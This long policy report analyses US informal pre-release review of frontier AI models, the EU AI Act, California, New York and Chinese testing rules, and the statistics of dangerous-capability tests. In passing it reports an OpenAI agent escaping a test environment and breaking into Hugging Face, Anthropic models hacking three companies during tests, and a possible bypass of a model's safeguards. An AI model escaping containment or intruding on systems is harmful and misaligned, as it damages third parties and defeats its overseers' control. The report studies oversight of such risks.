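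CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, according to Fortune (2026), and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

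A White House official disputed that the government gives permission for releases. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement added to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, and decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's "approve" of a week earlier, although Lutnick, unlike the official, was writing about a model under a formal restriction.

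The order's procedure played almost no part in either case. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models and its testers examined OpenAI's, but section 3 of the order gives it only a consultative role.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete and had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day the administration went through the framework with selected companies and told them it would not publish the text.

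According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. The government would store models in high-security environments and log who used them. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They wanted versions close to those companies planned to release, which is sensible because a test of an early version may reveal little about the finished product.

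The framework leaves out open models, which limits how much it can improve security. It also has little influence over Chinese companies. A source told Axios that the framework depends on firms that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. The case for keeping a time limit or the qualifications of a trusted partner secret seems much weaker. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the review with export rules for encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered those rules but kept its assessment methods classified. Exporters could work out their obligations without learning how the government breaks codes.

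Secrecy also favours the companies that officials briefed. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Semafor reported industry concern that firms without a briefing might stay out of a voluntary review because they knew too little about it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

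The White House had not published the text by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, and no official version had appeared by early December. Developers outside the process were still guessing at the definition of a covered model. One person told Axios, for its 9 September *Scoop* (2026), that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

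### Is it a licence?

Conner also wrote the fullest version of the argument that it is, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He works for that think tank, which is on the left. No single step creates a licensing regime, he argues, but the steps amount to one when taken together. His reasoning comes down to roughly this:

1. If a company cannot in practice release a product until officials agree, it needs a licence, whatever the officials call it.
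2. The government asks to examine the most capable models before release and to help choose who gets them first.
3. It has shown that it can force a model off the market overnight, and that it is willing to.
4. Developers therefore wait for a sign of approval before they release.

The definition in the first premise is fair, but it leaves out whether releasing a model without permission is an offence, which matters to companies. It would be an offence under a true licensing law, but a developer that ignored the government's objections under the order would break no law unless officials then used some other power against it.

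The lack of a formal licence can also make the developer's position worse. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, dislikes the FDA's methods but would prefer them to this informal review. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, within limits that Congress set. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, no hearing and no appeal, so it negotiated in private.

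Nobody seriously disputes the second premise, since it is in the text of the order, but its scope is easy to exaggerate. The White House science office insisted that the government was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it should not affect a small company with a modest chatbot. But the argument concerns the few companies at the frontier, whose newest models are all likely to be good at hacking and therefore to fall within that scope.

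#### The power to withdraw a model

The third premise depends on the events of 12 June. Section 3 could not have authorised them in law, because the order invokes no statute, as *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* observes, and courts would quickly block a mandatory permit that rested on the order alone. Commerce instead used its existing power over exports, which has its own licence requirement.

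This power is more limited than a general licence. The controls applied to foreign nationals, so a developer that verified its users' nationality, at some expense, could lawfully have kept serving Americans. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. It complied, and Commerce withdrew the controls within three weeks, apparently before any court had ruled on them. It is therefore uncertain how well a similar order would survive a legal challenge.

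The critics overreach when they describe the shutdown as punishment for refusing to cooperate. Conner writes that the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", and Londoño concludes that companies which avoid the tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had not avoided them, and the government acted on a tip from another company. Anthropic says the US government and AISI were among those who spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

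This should worry developers more than a penalty for refusing the test would. A company can avoid that penalty by taking the test, but Anthropic took it and still lost its product for 19 days. The lesson for the next company is to get the clearest possible sign of approval from the most senior official available, which is close to what the critics mean by a licence.

The export controls may have been retaliation for an earlier dispute. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the export controls. The evidence for a connection is circumstantial, and the Amazon report gave officials an independent reason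 to act, even if a weak one.

#### The national security case

The case for acting is stronger than the evidence in the Amazon report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, and Anthropic said it was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If someone had found a general way past Fable 5's safeguards, each day of delay would have let more people use that ability. An official who learned of a possible bypass on a Friday and could not yet tell how serious it was had reasonable grounds to stop access before investigating.

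Some of the critics accept part of this. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. De Mooy calls pre-release security review reasonable in principle. Events in July strengthened the general case for such review. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cyber security tests.

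None of this shows that the scheme isn't a licence. It is an argument for giving the government the power to stop a release, and most licensing systems rest on a similar argument. Officials are less likely to let a company release a model over their objections the more dangerous they believe these models to be.

#### What the companies did and said

OpenAI's behaviour is the main evidence that developers now wait for approval. It agreed to the limited preview but wrote in the same announcement that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. A company seldom launches its flagship product in a way it publicly objects to. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had watched a rival lose two products a fortnight earlier and thought that refusing would harm it more than complying.

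The timing complicates this a little, because OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month, so its cooperation began before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI had also expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it says it did not expect the government to approve each customer. That stricter condition came after 12 June.

Large developers may also gain from the arrangement. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading firms can use a partnership with the White House to borrow the state's authority and keep competitors out. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company would press for mandatory evaluations. This makes it less clear that OpenAI was acting under duress, though it could want a predictable rule that also burdens its rivals and still resent an improvised one that delayed its own launch.

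The licensing argument fits the events of June and July well. Officials decided when two companies could offer their best models to the general public, and a cabinet secretary used the word "approve". The argument fits the framework less well, because both episodes came before it and OpenAI treated them as an interim arrangement.

Whether the review is truly voluntary depends on what happens on day 31. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, notes that nobody outside the process knows what follows if the testers have not finished or if they disagree with the developer about a repair. De Mooy proposes that the developer should then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. That rule would justify calling the framework voluntary. Without it, developers would have to guess whether officials might respond to a release with another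 export control, and most would probably wait.

### What the critics fear

Conner worries mostly about favouritism. In his hypothetical examples, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Without published criteria or a public list of partners, an outsider could not rule out either case.

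On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, had warned in May that a light rule can become a strict one. China's algorithm registry began as a modest duty that applied after deployment. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned registration into a licence. Courts and a competitive press make that outcome less likely in the United States, but they can do little about conditions a company accepts in private.

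*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes nearly the opposite complaint. It praises the cyber benchmark as a sound foundation but objects that the review is not mandatory, so the government cannot bind a developer that is reckless or decides to stop cooperating. That was a fair reading of the text in early June, but the export controls soon showed that the government could bind an American developer. The objection still applies to developers abroad and to any company that publishes its weights before officials can act.

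### Who checks the NSA?

Even if the review were binding and its rules were published, the NSA would still help write the benchmark, and its director would still decide which models pass the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same authority sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch its mistakes.

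The order requires the director to consult other officials, but all of them work for the same president. CISA, one of the main bodies the director must consult, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, so it has its own use for a model that finds software flaws. This interest would make it a second party in conformity assessment terms.

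Liu would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run laboratories on long-term government contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and a national security centre run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

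The proposal would catch technical errors better than it would resist political pressure. A laboratory could rerun the benchmark and report that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place, without publishing anything secret. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. Liu counts the assessors' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would save time, but they also give a laboratory a reason to avoid embarrassing its sponsor. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the whole window is only 30 days.

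Her other, simpler proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models in early August, and none of the selection criteria were public. With Liu's criteria, a utility that runs part of the power grid could check whether it qualified and complain if a similar company got access first. Publishing the criteria would not reveal anything about the benchmark.

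### The bills in Congress

Critics who disagree on most other points want Congress to replace the arrangement with a law. Londoño wants a narrow law, with clear limits on the regulator and duties that apply only to significant risks. Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

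The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 comes closest to a full alternative. As De Mooy describes it, the bill would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, defined by a training threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure California uses. Developers could predict whether the law would cover their models, which is impossible with a classified benchmark. However, later training can make a model much more capable while adding few operations to the total.

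The other bills are narrower or less developed. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. This would give Congress some information about failures but would not govern releases. Conner calls the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to deal with the power to restrict models and the safeguards on that power. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of both parties, has also asked whether a statute should require frontier model review.

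## Testing required by law

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring private companies to test frontier models. The European Union has had such a law in force since August 2025. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. China requires a security assessment before a company opens a generative AI service to the public. Governments also require testing of their own AI systems. The US Defense Department, for example, has until January 2028 to assess its major ones.

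### Europe's duty on model developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and allows the European Commission to evaluate those models itself. It also requires a conformity assessment for AI systems put to risky uses.

Developers must test general-purpose models with systemic risk, whether the models pass the 10^25 computing threshold or the Commission designates them. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing, or red teaming.

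The Act does not specify which tests to run or what counts as a pass. If a developer finds that its model can guide an untrained person through half the steps of making a pathogen, it must assess and reduce that risk. The developer makes the first judgement of how much reduction is enough, and no official has to approve the result before release. Schwab and colleagues point out that the developer also does not have to involve anyone from outside.

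The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, supplies much of the detail missing from the EU AI Act. It lists the risks to look for, including loss of control over a model and help with biological weapons. It also covers human uplift testing, which compares what people can do with the model to what they can do without it. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who sign can cite it to show that they comply with the Act.

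A harmonised standard would carry more weight, because the law presumes that a developer who follows one complies. The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

#### The Commission's own tests

The Commission has the power to evaluate models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. It acts through its AI Office, after consulting a board of member state representatives.

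According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which quotes the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model only on one of two grounds. Either the documents it has obtained are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

The Commission can then appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft of the detailed procedure that also listed the model's weights and hosting infrastructure.

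Developers who refuse access face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it also applies to developers who neglect their own duty to evaluate. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

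Britain's AISI has none of these powers. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only one of them, the European AI Office, could act on its findings.

Still, the Commission can act only if the documentation is incomplete or it has a reason to investigate, so its power suits an inquiry better than a routine test before release. The model may have been on the market for months by the time the inquiry ends, and by then it would be too late to withdraw an open-weight model.

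### High-risk systems and the new timetable

Conformity assessment applies to AI systems, whichever model they run on. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III to the Act, such as hiring, border control or critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs outside assessment under a product law listed in Annex I. In both cases the maker must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, accuracy, cyber security and human oversight.

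Makers will do most of this work themselves. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance, can require an outside assessor. For a regulated product, the maker follows the procedure in that product's own law. Some of those laws let a maker assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI product, the maker has this option only if it also applies standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover every AI requirement. Most of the AI standards are unfinished, so few makers can use this option yet.

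The unfinished standards are also an official reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III uses were due to start. It left the developer's duty to evaluate models and the Commission's power to test them unchanged. These dates now apply:

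| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers must evaluate new general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models that were on the EU market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in products under Annex I |
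| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other systems on the market before the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies, so a maker that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without certification until such a change. This gives makers a reason to launch early, although a product that depends on frequent updates may soon lose its exemption.

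Whether the rules apply to the electricity utility's maintenance agent depends on how it is classified. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity. Under the omnibus, a system used solely for automation or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component, so the developer could argue that an agent that orders parts and books crews falls outside the rules. But a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. If a wrong work order could send a repair crew to a live line, the regulator would have a good argument that the agent is covered.

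Even if the regulator won that argument, the developer would assess its own agent. If the developer had put the agent on sale before 2 December 2027 and had not changed its design since, no assessment would be required.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gained time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. She is largely right that little of substance changed. The omnibus narrowed some definitions and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies, but high-risk systems will have to meet nearly the same requirements as before. Readers who think those requirements are sound will object more to the delay, which gives makers of Annex III systems another sixteen months before the requirements apply.

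The omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. Officials can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If the developer obstructs them, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

The Act's articles on models contain no such right of entry. The AI Office therefore has stronger powers to investigate a company's chatbot than to investigate the model it runs on, even though dangerous capabilities come from the model.

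If one of these systems needs an outside conformity assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it. The final text requires the Commission to give the work to a notified body, the EU's term for an officially designated assessor, though Schwab and colleagues write that the office performs the assessment itself. The developer pays the notified body directly.

### California and New York: publish a plan and follow it

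California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

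The developer must then follow its framework. If it says it will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons and skips one, it has broken the law. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

This design has an advantage over a list of tests in a statute, because testing methods change every few months and a developer can revise its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Outsiders can also compare frameworks and criticise the weak ones.

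But the developer writes the rules it must follow. If it promises to run twelve named tests, with a threshold for each, the attorney general can hold it to all twelve. Promising only to "assess risks using appropriate methods" carries much less legal risk. The law therefore penalises broken promises more reliably than weak ones, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less.

New York nearly required more. The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could hardly have known whether it complied without testing the model first. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025, and the agreed version follows California's law much more closely.

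It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### China: a pass mark for chatbots

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required any company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and it submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials there can run their own tests before they pass the file to the national office.

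Unlike the European and American laws, the Chinese system sets numerical pass marks. Under technical requirements from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, a company had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It tested its model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a separate set of legitimate questions, so a model that refused everything would fail.

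A company knows exactly what it has to achieve under these rules, and an official can repeat the test. But the 31 risks mostly concern the content of answers, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", so a company could pass comfortably without learning whether its model can break into a power station. A 90 per cent pass mark would also be far too lax for the most dangerous requests, since it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000.

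The measures set no fines of their own. They rely on the penalties in China's laws on cyber security, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service. The filing requirement gives officials more power than any of these penalties, because a company cannot lawfully open its service to the public without completing the filing.

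### What twenty other jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues checked whether twenty jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer require AI testing by law. The twenty include Britain, Japan, Kenya, Peru and the EU, which they counted as a single jurisdiction.

Five researchers read the authoritative texts of laws, bills, official guidance and strategies between 8 June and 30 July 2026. AI helped extract much of the information. The researchers normally recorded each relevant section of a document as one provision, and excluded defence and companies' voluntary promises. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

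The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, spread over sixteen jurisdictions:

- 90 record self-assessment, in which an organisation checks its own model or system
- 30 admit an independent third party
- 30 place the duty on a national authority
- 23 create evaluation machinery, such as a safety institute or a testing toolkit, without obliging anyone to undergo a test

These figures add up to 173 because a provision can count in more than one category. Self-assessment and third-party assessment describe who does the checking, and a rule that lets a bank test its own chatbot or hire a laboratory counts under both. The third figure concerns who bears the duty, and the fourth concerns whether the provision imposes a test at all. A law that told a ministry to set up a testing institute could therefore count both as a duty on a national authority and as a provision that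 imposes no test.

Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Four of those require an evaluation, and according to the paper's detailed findings, two of the four apply to the company that built the model. These are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. This contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The EU is therefore best treated as the only clear case, and South Korea as a doubtful one.

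The provisions are also vague about what to test. They include 16 kinds of test or check, usually with no threshold, benchmark or definition of failure. Safety testing is the most common, appearing in 21 provisions. Human uplift testing appears twice, in the EU's code and in a British document on AISI's methods. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear four times, three of them in one framework from the Australian state of New South Wales.

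These counts measure how much governments have written about testing, which may not match how much they require. A long guidance document with twenty short sections can produce more provisions than a strict law with one. The researchers also did not choose the jurisdictions at random, and they based their categories partly on the EU's Act, which makes the EU look more complete.

Counting only binding law may also understate the pressure on companies. Japan's procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to the government to pass a check before release and another after a major model update. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance tells licensed financial firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cyber security every year. Banks depend on the central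 bank for their licences, so they are unlikely to treat this guidance as optional. But this pressure affects suppliers and banks that the state already supervises, and a foreign model developer that sells to neither can ignore it.

Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would require AI testing, but none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form, partly because the government that took office in March had not supported it.

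A separate survey supports the general finding. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. The two studies used different samples and methods, so their agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat.

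### Duties on government itself

Governments can more easily require tests of the AI they use themselves, since they can give orders to their own departments. White House memoranda require US civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment. The Defense Department's duty comes instead from a statute, the US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act.

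Section 1533 requires the department to set up a team under its chief digital and AI officer by June 2026. The team has until June 2027 to write a standard assessment framework, including performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. The department must then use the framework to assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028. It may count assessments by other agencies, so a CAISI evaluation could reduce the testing it has to do itself.

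To count as major, a system must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the department must also use it each year, and it must support military activities or the department's own business.

The second condition is odd because it would exempt a system that helps 200 analysts choose targets but could cover a personnel tool with 600 users. The number of users is a reasonable measure of how widely an error will spread in an office, but it is a poor guide to how much harm one error can do in a war.

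Congress set no penalty for missing the deadlines, but the Secretary of Defense has some reason to meet them because he must brief the congressional defence committees, which help set his budget, within 30 days of each step. The section does not forbid the department to keep using a system that performs badly. The team closes at the end of 2030, when another part of the department takes over.

#### Do agencies already have to evaluate?

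Ho and colleagues argue that other agencies also have statutory evaluation duties, under laws that Congress passed without AI in mind. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals for their programmes, then measure and report the results. The Evidence Act calls for plans to evaluate what agencies do, and procurement law ties purchases to testing and performance. They reason that an agency that uses AI to run a programme cannot properly evaluate the programme without evaluating the AI. Unlike the White House memoranda, these statutes stay in force until Congress repeals them.

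The article's own account of the 1993 act shows that such a duty can achieve little, because agencies learned to choose targets they could reliably meet. The Social Security Administration set a target of 215 days for processing initial disability claims and relied on automation to reduce its backlog. Its inventory of AI uses included a machine-learning tool for identifying high-risk claims.

But its performance plan had almost nothing on how the agency would measure the accuracy of its automated systems. Under a separate goal, the agency tracked total overpayments and underpayments, but those totals would not show whether the tool was making mistakes about particular groups of claimants. An agency could meet its speed target with a tool that got more claims wrong.

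Ho and colleagues argue persuasively that agencies have the authority to evaluate their AI and a general duty to evaluate the work it supports. It is much less clear that an agency breaks the law by leaving a particular tool untested, because the 1993 act lets agencies choose their own measures, so a court would have little to enforce. The argument is more useful to an official who needs a legal basis for running a proper trial than to an outsider who wants to force one.

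### A model that never leaves the company

Most of these duties begin when somebody releases, sells or buys an AI product, so they do not yet apply when a developer lets only its own staff and software agents use its most capable model. Such a model could still do harm. Thieves could steal it, or it could damage other people's computers, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face in July. The developer might also use it to build the next model, and nobody outside the company would know how capable either model was.

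China's measures do not cover this model, because they exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Section 1533 covers it only if the Defense Department uses it. AISI, CAISI and the American pre-release review all depend on the developer's agreement. The review's 30-day window also precedes a release to trusted partners, which may never happen.

The Commerce Department's June export directive to Anthropic applied even to the company's own foreign employees. A similar order could restrict an internal model at any laboratory that employs foreigners, which is probably all of them. But officials would have to know about the model first, and the order would limit who may use it without requiring anyone to test it.

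#### The European answer

The EU's AI Act is less clear, but it may cover a model that its developer uses only internally. The Act applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That seems to exempt a model that stays inside the company, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the Union.

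Recital 97 of the Act contains an exception for purely internal processes. It applies only if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model carries no systemic risk. The most capable models do not meet the last condition. If the developer's engineers in Paris use such a model through an internal coding tool, there is a strong argument that the developer must evaluate it under Article 55.

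Two objections weaken that argument. First, a recital explains a law and cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain, so a court might give more weight to the plain meaning of placing a model on the market. Second, a developer that uses the model only in San Francisco has put nothing into service in the Union, so the Act would probably not apply until the company offered the model or something built on it to Europeans.

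#### The Californian answer

California's law expressly requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. New York's law adopts much of California's, so similar requirements for internal use should apply there from January.

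The duty is still fairly light. Developers don't have to publish a report on a model they keep in-house, as they do for one they release, so the state may be the only outsider to learn anything about it. The state receives the developer's own summary of tests the developer chose, and the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test the model. An official who thought the summary too reassuring could ask questions, and the attorney general could sue if it contained a materially false statement, but neither could easily find out whether the summary was accurate without access to the model or help from an employee.

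If the Act applies to an internal model, the Commission can demand access and run its own tests, which nobody in California can do under Senate Bill 53. But the Commission first has to learn that the model exists. Developers must notify it within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold for systemic risk, and a company whose lawyers believe that the Act does not apply to its internal model will not send the notice.

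## What a test result can and cannot show

If a model gives a tester real help with a biological weapon, the regulator knows the model is capable of it. Failure on every attempt is much weaker evidence that the model is incapable, because it might have succeeded with more computing power, a better prompt or a different task.

### The steps of a dangerous-capability test

Testers first choose a threat and state it precisely. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the threat that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon.

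Nobody can test that directly, so testers substitute tasks that resemble parts of it. Anthropic used two long virology tasks, a set of virology questions with images, and a test of whether the model could get DNA designs past synthesis companies' screening. It also asked experts to work through scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most the model can do, through prompts, tools, the amount of computing and the removal of safeguards. The finished model tended to refuse some of these tasks, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

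The testers then score the work and compare the scores with thresholds:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the average for human experts |
| Getting past DNA screening | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All five criteria for all 10 |

These thresholds are partly a matter of convention. Nobody has shown that a novice becomes dangerous with a model that scores 0.81 but not with one that scores 0.79. Anthropic also plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory.

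### From a score to a release

The reasoning that leads from these scores to a decision about release runs roughly like this:

1. The model passed the threshold on most of the tasks.
2. A model that can do these tasks can probably help with the real work.
3. Some people would use that help to cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped them.
4. The proposed safeguards make this unlikely enough.
5. The developer can therefore release the model with those safeguards.

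The capability test supports only the first step of the argument. Weapons specialists have to judge whether the tasks resemble the real work, and intelligence agencies know more than testers about who might attempt it. The safeguards need separate tests. People must also decide how unlikely harm has to be, because a test cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

After the model scored above the threshold, Anthropic concluded that it may have the capability and treated it as though it did. Anthropic still released the general version, Fable 5.1, but with filters, controls on who could bypass them, and protection against theft of the weights.

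Anthropic also considered a worse threat, in which the model replaces the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. It decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach that level, partly because no expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. But the ratings varied widely, with two chemistry experts finding it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it zero out of four. When so few experts disagree so much, a negative conclusion is mostly a matter of judgement. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty and restricted advanced biology work anyway.

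### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a cyber task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a run this clean would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Attacks on the model could therefore succeed nearly 6 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

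When every attempt fails, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 independent failures, which is feasible for short questions but not for long attacks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at one simulated attack. At that limit, 3,000 attempts could use 300 billion tokens.

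The attempts are also rarely independent. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each task, which is a sensible way to measure reliability. But a model that lacks knowledge a task requires will probably fail all five times for the same reason. Suppose the 50 failures are five attempts at each of ten tasks. If attempts at the same task always end the same way, the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper bound for a new task of the same kind rises to 26 per cent.

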